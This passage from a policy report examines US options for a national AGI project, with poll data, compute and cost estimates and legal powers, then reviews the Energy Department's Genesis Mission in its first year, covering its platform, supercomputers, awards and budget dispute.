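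Some experts therefore advise against planning around a date. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI within five years. At a meeting of lawmakers and researchers described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants broadly agreed that the dangers grow as AI systems gain abilities and don't depend on a single milestone. This agreement helps with planning, but not with predicting whether the United States or China will be ahead.

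### What Americans say they want

Opinion polls measure what the public would support, and public support affects how long a government could keep up a race or a slowdown. Polls can't show whether China is racing or whether an AI system is safe. Their results depend heavily on whether the question makes people choose between two things they want.

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, who has long warned about Chinese competition. About 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But when asked to choose, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules.

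At least 59 percent of the sample must have given both answers, so most Americans apparently want the United States to lead and also want safety rules. However, the question about speed and rules didn't mention China. If it had said that slower development would let China take the lead, support for rules would probably have been lower, though the survey can't show by how much.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in the autumn of 2025. A combined 64 percent thought either that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This figure can't be compared directly with Gallup's 80 percent, because Gallup asked about rules for AI in general.

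Neither survey measures how much people would give up for safety. Someone can favor slower development in a poll and still vote for a candidate who promises to beat China, because other issues matter more to them. The players of Intelligence Rising seem to have expected this, since AI decided an American presidential election in only a few of their games, and only near the end.

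## Designs for a national AGI effort, with their costs

A government that wants to reach AGI first has to decide how much of the work to take over from private companies. It could run its own project, pay developers to do the work, or remove obstacles for developers and wait. Advocates of each approach have published proposals, which differ mainly in who would own the finished models, pay for them, guard them, and decide when to use them. Several of the best-known proposals don't specify some of these details.

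### A "Manhattan Project" run through contracts

The best-known call for a crash program is the first item in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as AI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". That is close to what most writers call superintelligence, so the program could have built what most people would call AGI and still have been years from its goal.

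The commission recommended that Congress authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually funds programs of this kind one year at a time, so a company with a multiyear contract could order chips and power plants with more confidence. The commission also recommended that the defense secretary give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defense orders. A factory that couldn't fill all its orders on time would then have to supply an AI data center before, say, a city's power company.

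Despite its name, this looks more like ordinary military purchasing than like the government-owned wartime project. The companies would probably keep their models, though the commission didn't say so, nor did it say who would control their use. It also gave no specific funding plan, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, suggested faster permits for data centers as an example of how government and industry might work together, according to ThePrint.

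The members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission approved their whole report unanimously, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024). But Congress often doesn't act on the commission's recommendations, according to *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for a militarized race "threadbare", which is fair, given how little sign there is of a Chinese crash program. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions, a way to slow China down without the government having to build anything.

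### Several moonshots at once

The Special Competitive Studies Project, Eric Schmidt's think tank, sent its own plan, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, to the incoming president in January 2025. It recommends several parallel "moonshot" programs, on the grounds that AGI depends on more than hardware and the country can afford to try different approaches.

One of the programs would build a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, where the military could approve and build it quickly and agencies would have ready access to AGI applications. The president's AI adviser would oversee the project and a general would lead it, as in Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 program for Covid-19 vaccines. In that program, the government paid several companies in advance and let them keep ownership of their vaccines, so the model doesn't require public ownership.

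The think tank also wants a national infrastructure bank to offer cheap loans, guarantee private ones and buy shares in AGI projects. Guarantees cost the government less at first than direct funding, but taxpayers would bear the loss if demand for AI fell and a data center company couldn't repay its guaranteed loans. The memo includes no total cost estimate, and it lists nationalization among the issues for the government to clarify.

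### Aschenbrenner's merged project

Aschenbrenner's plan goes further. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the government will take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people support the idea. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and the leading developers would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept strict vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

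He doesn't think the researchers need to become government employees. The developers, cloud companies and government might form a joint venture, or the developers might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. After the most dangerous period, the companies could sell civilian products based on the technology, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

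His main argument is that neither a chief executive nor a nonprofit's board should control superintelligence if it becomes the most powerful military weapon. He says courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while AI companies' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also wants the Senate to confirm the project's leaders, because Congress as a whole knew nothing about the original Manhattan Project.

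*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* uses electricity as a counterexample to the claim that military importance alone leads to nationalization. Every modern army needs electricity, but private companies developed it and still produce most of it. Governments also buy steel, explosives and computers from private companies, often as one customer among many. These examples answer the general claim well, but they are a weaker answer to Aschenbrenner's particular fear, since no steel company could use its product to overthrow the government. His project makes most sense if the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

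### Leaving the developers in charge

A more modest proposal came out of a September 2025 meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and industry experts at the US Capitol. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants doubted a state-led project was feasible and thought it might do harm, because AI research is mostly private and spread around the world. The federation instead suggested a coordination hub, modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from many agencies. The hub would collect reports of dangerous incidents, prepare for emergencies and give developers a secure way to tell the government about risks, but it would not direct their research.

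Under this partnership, companies would keep their models and their investors would continue funding development. The government would need enough experts to test models independently, which costs far less than training them. But a hub that only shares information couldn't stop a company from deploying a model that the hub's analysts considered unsafe.

American Global Strategies, a consultancy founded by former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, wants the government to do even less. Its *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* recommends light regulation, lenient antitrust enforcement, quicker permits and a law to make the AI Action Plan permanent. The firm would limit export controls to specific security risks and leave them under the president's control. It also expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to have a significant presence in the Chinese market, so on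 this view selling to China can be part of winning.

This market-led design costs the treasury least. Its weakness is security, because a company pays the whole cost of protecting its models but suffers only part of the damage if China steals one. A company looking after its shareholders would therefore spend less on protection than the country would want, and the same is true of safety testing.

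### International and limited projects

Some proposals would have governments build AGI together. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how desirable that would be. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), the philosopher MacAskill tentatively favors the idea and includes a draft treaty in plain English. He says he doesn't plan to continue this line of research.

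Aschenbrenner would also bring in allies. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb. An AI version could include Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and Japan and South Korea, which are important to the chip supply. Partners contribute money and can restrain each other, but including them gives more people access to secrets. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, came with the British team. Partners also could not be sure of a lasting share, since Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets in 1946.

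A national project could also be limited to basic training and safety testing. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests this as one option. The central laboratory would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. Of these designs, this is the closest to a safety-first laboratory, because no company could sell the strongest models before the tests were complete.

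The commission, the Special Competitive Studies Project and Aschenbrenner don't give the Department of Energy's laboratories a role in building AGI, so the last column of this table is an inference from what the laboratories already do well.

| Design | Who owns the models | Who pays | Who guards them | Who decides on deployment | Work that would suit the national laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
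| Commission's program | Left open, probably companies | Congress | Left open | Left open | Testing under contract |
| Parallel moonshots | Left open | Congress, with loans to attract private money | The military, at its own base | The government, for security uses | Classified science on the new cluster |
| Aschenbrenner's project | A joint venture or contractors | Congress | Intelligence agencies and the project | A government chain of command | Secure sites and weapons-related tests |
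| Partnership with a coordination hub | Companies | Investors | Companies | Companies, except for government uses | Independent tests |
| Market-led policy | Companies | Investors | Companies | Companies | Scientific data and automated laboratories |
| Central training and testing | The project, which shares them | Probably Congress | The government | The project first, then companies | Safety tests before release |
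| International project, in its simplest form | Member governments | Member governments | Member governments | Member governments jointly | Methods of inspection |

### How large a national project could be

None of these proposals includes a full budget. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) tried to estimate how large a project the United States could build if it spent the same share of its economy on AI as it once spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. They didn't estimate what AGI would cost, which nobody knows.

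At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, equivalent to $122 billion in 2025. NASA spent about 0.8 percent at the height of Apollo, equivalent to $244 billion. Berg and Ho used the higher figure and assumed three years of spending, followed by a single training run.

| Step in the estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Spending | $244 billion a year for three years |
| Share spent on hardware | 80 percent |
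| Computing speed per dollar, first year | 22 billion operations a second |
| Improvement in speed per dollar | 30 percent a year |
| Length of the training run | 100 days |
| Share of the chips' top speed achieved | 40 percent |
| Gain from less precise arithmetic | Twofold |
| Total | 1.2 × 10^29 operations |

With the yearly improvement, three years of spending buy as much computing power as 3.99 years would at first-year prices (1 + 1.3 + 1.69). By Berg and Ho's figures, the total is about 5,700 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which they round up to 10,000.

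Their second method assumes that Nvidia's sales keep growing at their recent rate. American buyers would then spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware and own the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho calculate that this hardware could do about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Their headline estimate, 2 × 10^29, lies between the results of the two methods. A training run of that size would use about 500 times as much computation as the largest one known when they wrote, and would come roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

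They expected such a run to need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired generation in 2027, and building enough generation for the project might cost about $8 billion. Electricity would therefore be a small part of the project's cost, and they thought chips would run short before electricity did.

The power figure may be too low. Berg and Ho list 40 percent efficiency among their power assumptions, but a chip doing 40 percent of its maximum arithmetic can draw much more than 40 percent of its maximum power. If they multiplied the chips' maximum power by 40 percent, removing that step would raise the requirement to about 18.5 gigawatts.

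Their date is optimistic too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that very large data centers take one to three years to build, and mentions a Meta site of more than 1.5 gigawatts that will take four or five years. A project of this size that began in late 2026 would be very unlikely to finish by the end of 2027. Developers also have to run smaller experiments before starting a huge training run, and extra money can't eliminate all of this delay. Berg and Ho acknowledge this problem and the chance that a war over Taiwan would interrupt the chip supply.

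### What private spending has changed

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that a national AGI project would spend $244 billion a year if it took the same share of the economy as Apollo did. Less than a year later, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026. That is about three times that budget and six times what the project would spend each year at the Manhattan Project's share of the economy.

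The two sums cover different things. The companies spend some of their money on foreign data centers, ordinary cloud services and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. They will use much of the new compute to answer customers' questions instead of training models. Still, $244 billion of government money in 2026 would have added only a third to the four companies' planned spending, and part of it would have gone to higher prices while chip factories expanded.

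The government could still concentrate compute that companies now spread among competing projects. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four or five times as much compute, worth about a year of progress at recent rates. Merging only the best-known developers might achieve less. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If the three had equal shares, a merger would triple what each had. Compute for the largest training runs is growing fourfold a year, so tripling it would gain nine or ten months.

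The merger would also increase compute only once. After that, compute would grow no faster than chip factories and power companies allowed, and perhaps more slowly. Developers use much of their compute to serve paying customers, so a project that took it over for a long training run would lose some of the income that pays for the next run. The government would have to replace that income or accept slower growth.

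Aschenbrenner's costs are higher because he has a bigger cluster in mind. *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, estimates that a cluster 10,000 times as powerful as a GPT-4-era one could cost $1 trillion if computing power per dollar improves by about 35 percent a year. He adds that the same money might buy three times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total capital spending on AI at almost $1 trillion a year already. Private companies together therefore spend about as much each year as a trillion-dollar cluster would cost, though no single company could easily pay for one.

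### One project or several

Because private companies are spending so much, the case for a merger depends less on money than on security, safety and control. Forethought has analyzed the choice in the most detail and concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, though it is very unsure.

A merger would stop American developers from racing each other. A single project could delay a training run without being overtaken by a domestic competitor. But teams inside the project might still compete, and the government could instead keep several companies separate and bind them to the same rules. Competition can also help safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems and some customers prefer safer products.

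Security is the advocates' strongest argument. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. Outsiders can't check this, but having more developers gives thieves more targets. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 20 percent chance of having its best model stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 67 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single project with the same protection. A single project could also have more money for security and closer help from intelligence agencies.

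However, a merged project would be a much more attractive target. A successful thief would get the combined work of the whole industry, and China might attack earlier and harder. Forethought therefore expects a merger to be better at stopping weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, than at stopping China. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several separate companies, but admits that its researchers aren't security experts.

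A national project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooled compute might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety work, but bureaucracy could slow the project, and fewer teams would try fewer ideas. China might also respond with a merger of its own or a blockade of Taiwan. It has so far left its chips spread among many users, and an American national project would give it a strong reason to pool them. If the US government had justified the project by the need to beat China, it might find it politically hard to use a longer lead for a pause.

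Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. It fears that the people running a government project could use superintelligence to overthrow the government, as Aschenbrenner fears a company's chief executive could. With only one project, few outsiders would have the skill to discover that someone had secretly trained the AI to serve a particular leader. The project would also have little commercial reason to give the public access to its best systems. Laws could require it to share them, but a very powerful project might ignore or change those laws, whereas competing companies would be harder to abolish.

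Both fears are reasonable, but a mistaken merger would be harder to undo. Someone who thinks loss of control is very likely may still prefer a merger, because stopping the domestic race would be worth more to them. Forethought's researchers put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many others do, and they say this affects their conclusion.

They also reject the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. Suppose each project costs $500 billion and the market is worth $1.2 trillion. Two equal competitors could each take in $600 billion and make a profit. If the market were worth $800 billion, both would lose money and only one could survive.

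Forethought suggests keeping the leader from pulling too far ahead by requiring it to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. A tenfold difference in compute corresponds to about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly a year of recent progress. The leader would keep a substantial reward for being first, but its American rivals would never be much more than a year behind.

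### What the president can order, and what needs Congress

The president's main legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It allows the government to put defense orders ahead of others and to direct scarce materials where it needs them. Officials used it more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Berg and Ho. Congress must periodically renew most of the act's powers.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a president might use the act to get nearly the same result as nationalization. The government would order developers to accept contracts with its project and would direct most of the available computing power to it. The developers would remain private companies, but no one outside the project would have enough computing power to train a frontier model.

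A court might not accept such a broad use of the Defense Production Act. The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and needed for defense, and that the government can't otherwise get enough without serious disruption. The act's rules also let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, and a developer could argue that it doesn't supply AGI. Berg and Ho suggest that the government could requisition power plants under the act, but Congress let its original requisition powers lapse in 1953.

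Outright seizure would be harder still. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A 1948 law does let the president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but the law was meant for factories, and it is unclear how it would apply to a trained model. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes.

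| Action | Power that exists | What would need Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Put AI equipment first in line | The defense secretary can give a DX rating | Money to pay for the orders |
| Demand information from developers | The Defense Production Act, which Biden used in 2023 for reports on large training runs | A permanent duty to report |
| Help developers cooperate | The act protects some defense agreements from antitrust claims | Full protection for a merger |
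| Send scarce chips to one project | Probably the act, within limits | A clear ban on training elsewhere |
| Take ownership of models | Very little | A new law and compensation |
| Join an international project | The president can negotiate | Funding, and two-thirds of the Senate for a formal treaty |

The designs that leave companies in charge could begin almost at once, because agencies can already share information and test models that developers submit voluntarily. The infrastructure bank and the larger government projects would need new laws or money. A president could start assembling Aschenbrenner's project under emergency powers, but would need Congress to fund the trillions of dollars of chips and power plants.

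## The Genesis Mission's first year at the national labs

The Genesis Mission, the federal government's main AI program at the national laboratories, applies AI to science and does not try to build AGI. President Trump created it on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363, which directs the Department of Energy to speed up research by connecting the laboratories' supercomputers, data and instruments to AI. He and the program's director, Darío Gil, have called it the administration's Manhattan or Apollo project, according to El País' *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026). By its first anniversary, the program had 297 research projects and one new supercomputer, but its budget for the next year was not settled.

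### The order and the people in charge

The order makes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, responsible for the program, while the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other federal agencies. Gil, who used to run research at IBM, leads the program day to day as under secretary for science. He manages the Office of Science and its ten laboratories. McKenzie (2025) reported in *FYI science policy briefs* that a reorganization in November 2025 also gave him a new office for AI and quantum computing. The three laboratories that design nuclear weapons answer to a different under secretary, so Gil needs that official's cooperation to use their computers and data.

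Trump's order set a deadline for the department to choose a list of scientific challenges, and the department published 26 in February 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). Wright had until late March to plan how to protect the program's data from hackers, and until about the middle of the year to demonstrate the first version of a shared research platform (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). The department has since unveiled the platform, but Gil had said in January that he would deliver it in stages (FedScoop, *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*), so the unveiling is weak evidence of how much of it works.

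The department's overall goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years. Gil presents this as a competition with China. At an event in April, he warned that the United States couldn't afford to fall behind in using AI for scientific discovery (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). This competition is more like the contest to spread AI through the economy than like a race to AGI, because a country could win it with models someone else built.

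### How the platform works

The Genesis Mission's platform is officially called the American Science and Security Platform. According to IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, it is meant to combine datasets, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories, which researchers would access through a new cloud service.

The data come from decades of experiments and simulations. Most need work before anyone can train a model on them, because teams recorded measurements in different formats and often left out details that a human colleague would have known. Gil said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that staff had prepared hundreds of datasets but a "huge amount of effort" remained.

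Conventional supercomputers can create more data by simulating things that are hard to measure, such as the inside of a fusion reactor. These simulations can take weeks, so researchers use the results to train a neural network, called a surrogate model, to predict what the simulation would calculate. A surrogate can run thousands or tens of thousands of times faster, according to POWER's *The Genesis Mission*, so an engineer could compare many reactor designs in an afternoon. It is least reliable for designs unlike those in its training data, and these unfamiliar designs are often the most interesting. Researchers still have to check the best designs it finds with the full simulation or an experiment.

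AI agents are supposed to connect these steps. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan a task, run other software and choose what to do next based on the results. For example, an agent searching for a stronger alloy might test 10,000 recipes on a surrogate, send the best 20 to a supercomputer and choose three for a laboratory to make. A robot could then mix and heat the samples, an instrument could measure them, and the agent could use the measurements to choose the next recipes. Gil expects agents to eventually carry out the whole scientific method, from forming a hypothesis to analyzing the results, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026).

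An earlier experiment at Lawrence Berkeley shows why people need to check that work. In 2023 the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the data and argued that none of the compounds was new. The software that analyzed the products had probably misidentified some of them.

Gil also counts quantum computers as part of the platform, though they are further from being useful. In September 2026 the department started a separate competition to make them useful to scientists by 2028.

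A platform that combines so much valuable data would attract spies. Gil said in February that teams were using AI to attack their own systems and fixing the weaknesses they found.

### One project, from question to result

GridFM, a project led by Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, works on electric grid planning. Before a utility adds a power line or connects a data center, its engineers have to check whether any part of the grid would overload, including if another part failed. They do this by solving equations for the flow of power through every line.

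If a grid has 10,000 lines and transformers, testing the loss of each one in every hour of a year takes about 88 million calculations for a single expansion plan. In practice, engineers therefore test only a small selection of these cases.

An emulator such as GridFM stands in for these calculations. Researchers solve the equations for many situations, train a neural network on the answers, and test it on situations it hasn't seen. Planners can then use the network to screen far more cases and rerun the worrying ones with the original equations. According to POWER, the emulator should speed up the calculations by a factor of 100. Gil described a study of the Texas grid in which 20 years' worth of simulations would take two months, a similar speedup.

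The department has since funded a successor, GridFM 2.0, to simulate up to a billion scenarios in 24 hours, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). At that speed, the engineers in the example could test 11 complete plans a day. But an emulator that was right 99.9 percent of the time would get a million of those billion scenarios wrong. Engineers would catch the false alarms when they reran them, but might never recheck a dangerous case the emulator had marked safe.

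The project doesn't have a confirmed result yet. Gil's Texas study was a scenario, and the department's anniversary fact sheet describes GridFM 2.0 in the future tense. Even if GridFM 2.0 works, it would speed up only the planning. A new power line also needs permits, land and years of construction.

A related project may help sooner because it addresses a simpler problem. Between 80 and 90 percent of applications to connect new power plants and other projects to the grid contain mistakes. The department is developing agents to help applicants correct these mistakes before filing, which could let the engineering studies start up to a year earlier.

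### The new machines and what the companies get

Lux, at Oak Ridge, is the program's first new AI supercomputer. It opened to scientists on November 16, 2026, with more than 4,000 AI chips from the American company AMD (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). The department and its partners finished it in less than a year. The larger machines they announced in October 2025 are still to come.

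| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X | In use |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | Delivery due in 2028 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell planned | Planned for the first half of 2026, apparently late |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell planned | Apparently not yet in use |

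The Argonne entries are partly inferred. On November 24 the department said it had deployed its "first" such supercomputer, meaning Lux, which suggests that neither Argonne machine was running.

Lux ranks 14th on the Top500 list of supercomputers. A Chinese machine, LineShine, has led the list since June with ten times Lux's speed, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. The list ranks machines by their speed at the very precise arithmetic used in traditional simulations, so it doesn't show which machine would be better for AI.

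Lux and Discovery are part of a $1 billion deal between the department and AMD, according to Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. About half of Lux's computing time goes to the Genesis Mission and the rest to AMD. Sharing the machine let the laboratory get modern chips quickly, since a public purchase of this size usually takes years. In return, AMD gets computing time and a prominent customer to show to others.

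Other companies contribute through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which grew from about 40 members in July to about 70 in November. Its members, which include AI developers and chipmakers, have promised $2.5 billion, up from $800 million in July. Much of this is access to models and computers. Google's contribution, for example, is $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, according to the American Institute of Physics.

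Such gifts may cost the companies much less than their stated value. If Google charges a dollar for a service that costs it 50 cents to provide, $40 million in credits costs it $20 million, or less if the computers would otherwise have been idle. The gifts may also bring the companies business later, because a laboratory that has built its work around one company's model will find it expensive to switch. The credits are useful to scientists, but a laboratory can't use them to pay salaries or repair an X-ray source.

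Companies can also join the research teams. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that these companies usually own what they invent, while the government gets the right to use it. A company can therefore use public money and a laboratory's instruments to develop a product, as SEMATECH's suppliers did with Sandia's help.

### The first-year record

In March 2026 the department offered $293 million for research on 21 of its challenges and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. It announced 278 winning projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The national laboratories therefore lead less than a third of these projects, although people often describe Genesis as a national laboratory program.

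The largest July award provides $60 million over three years to help build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. AIP reports that the department was putting over $250 million into the research awards. If that sum covers all 278 projects, the other 277 get an average of roughly $700,000 each, enough for a small team to try an idea.

In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, along with a few smaller ones (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed computer model of its experimental reactor to plan the reactor's operation. Berkeley leads a project to let AI run particle accelerators at several laboratories, and the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold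 to train better models. The department also announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026).

The program's 297 projects involve 369 institutions, and its list of challenges has grown to 33. FedScoop reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, though the department counts 20 participating agencies. These figures show strong interest in the program, but they measure inputs, and projects chosen in July and October have had little time to produce discoveries.

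### How much of the money is new

Little of the Energy Department's own Genesis money appears to be new. By the spring, the department had awarded $320 million for the platform and AI models, and was about to award another $294 million to research teams. IFP found that most of this $614 million came from the department's ordinary annual budget, including money for work the Office of Science already supported, or from funds the laboratories set aside for their own research. Some came from the 2025 budget law, which gave the department $150 million for scientific AI models, or at most about a quarter of the total.

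The $5 billion from federal agencies is harder to assess because it combines money for different years. The Defense Department said in July that it was on track to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion after that, which Congress hadn't yet approved. Agencies can also count AI projects that they would have funded anyway.

In a November interview, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting funds from other research to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He also told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting the program and that he had no higher priority than persuading Congress to provide more.

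Whether the program has diverted money depends partly on what counts as diversion. One of the October awards goes to MIT physicists who will use AI to speed up calculations about the particles inside atoms. If the department would otherwise have paid the same group to do those calculations without AI, physics has lost nothing and may have gained a better method. But if the award replaced a grant to physicists whose work doesn't suit AI, they have lost their funding even though the department's total for physics is unchanged. Finding out which happened more often would require comparing individual grants from before and after the program began.

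The budget leaves little room for Genesis to grow without cuts elsewhere. The House bill for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee. That is $125 million more than the year before, a 1.5 percent increase that is probably below inflation. If an extra $200 million of the office's budget went to Genesis, the office's other programs would have $75 million less, even before inflation.

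Cuts at other agencies could damage research more than diverting resources to Genesis would. Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Biden, welcomed the program's awards but told Liu that the White House also wanted to cut the National Science Foundation by 55 percent. The foundation's budget would fall from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion, a reduction about ten times the largest sum now under discussion in the Senate for Genesis. Congress largely reversed the administration's earlier science cuts in January 2026, so the request isn't a reliable forecast of the final budget.

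### The budget dispute

The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for Gil's AI and quantum office. Both chambers rejected the request, but not Genesis itself. The House committee names the program among the work it wants the Office of Science to support. *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill* (Picon, 2026) reports that the committee's bill would move money from renewable energy and spend more on AI. The Senate committee's draft, released in November, would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three offices. That is 39 percent of what the White House requested for one office, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same activities.

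The laboratories are operating at 2026 spending levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11, 2026. By late November the House had passed only three of the 12 regular spending bills and the Senate had passed none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Negotiations had stalled and a government shutdown was becoming more likely, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

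Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections and take over in January. Patty Murray, who is set to lead the Senate's spending committee, wants another stopgap law until then so that her party has more influence over the final budget. Stopgap laws usually keep spending at the previous year's level and prevent agencies from starting new programs. Existing Genesis projects could probably continue under one, but Gil would have to wait for the increase he wants. Short-term funding is an awkward way to pay for what he describes as a ten-year effort.

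### Whether it is a Manhattan Project for AI

The Manhattan Project is a poor comparison for Genesis because the two differ in cost and purpose. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took a share of the economy equal to $122 billion a year today, about 260 times the Senate's limit for Genesis. It had to produce one weapon, and everyone could tell whether it worked. Genesis supports hundreds of separate projects, and at a November event described by MeriTalk, Gil and the laboratory directors declined to define its success by a single achievement.

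The department isn't training a frontier model in any of the projects it has described. The order calls for "scientific foundation models", which learn from data such as protein structures or climate simulations and can then be used for many tasks within a field. Argonne received $30 million to work on such models, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025). These models could be very useful to chemists but still be unable to write a contract or run a business. Researchers use the companies' models for general reasoning and programming. Gil complained to FedScoop that discussion of the program focused too much on AI, when its purpose was to help science and engineering.

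The laboratories also lack the compute. Each of Lux's chips can do about 2.5 quadrillion operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Running 4,000 of them for 100 days at 40 percent of that speed would give about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, or 1.6 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. Genesis gets only half of the machine's time, so its total would be slightly below GPT-4's. The largest training run known in mid-2025 used more than 20 times Genesis's total.

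By the same method, Solstice's 100,000 chips could do about 8 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, twice the largest training run known in mid-2025. If compute for the largest runs keeps growing fourfold a year, that would be enough to train a frontier model in early 2026, but not by the time Solstice is likely to be ready. To train one, the laboratory would also have to keep hundreds of scientific teams off the machine for more than three months and find engineers who know how to do it.

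The gap in money is even wider. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $725 billion on capital projects in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the Senate's yearly limit for Genesis in less than six hours. The agencies' $5 billion and the companies' $2.5 billion in contributions together equal about 1 percent of what the four companies planned to spend in that one year. Gil has acknowledged a gap in the government's AI computing capacity, and his plans depend on using the companies' computers.

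The Exascale Computing Project is a much closer precedent for Genesis than the Manhattan Project. Like Genesis, it brought together many laboratories and relied on companies for hardware, but it spent only a small part of its budget on AI, which has been central to Genesis from the start. It also had measurable targets for its software, while Genesis aims to double the country's research productivity, which is much harder to check.

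### How to measure a doubling of research productivity

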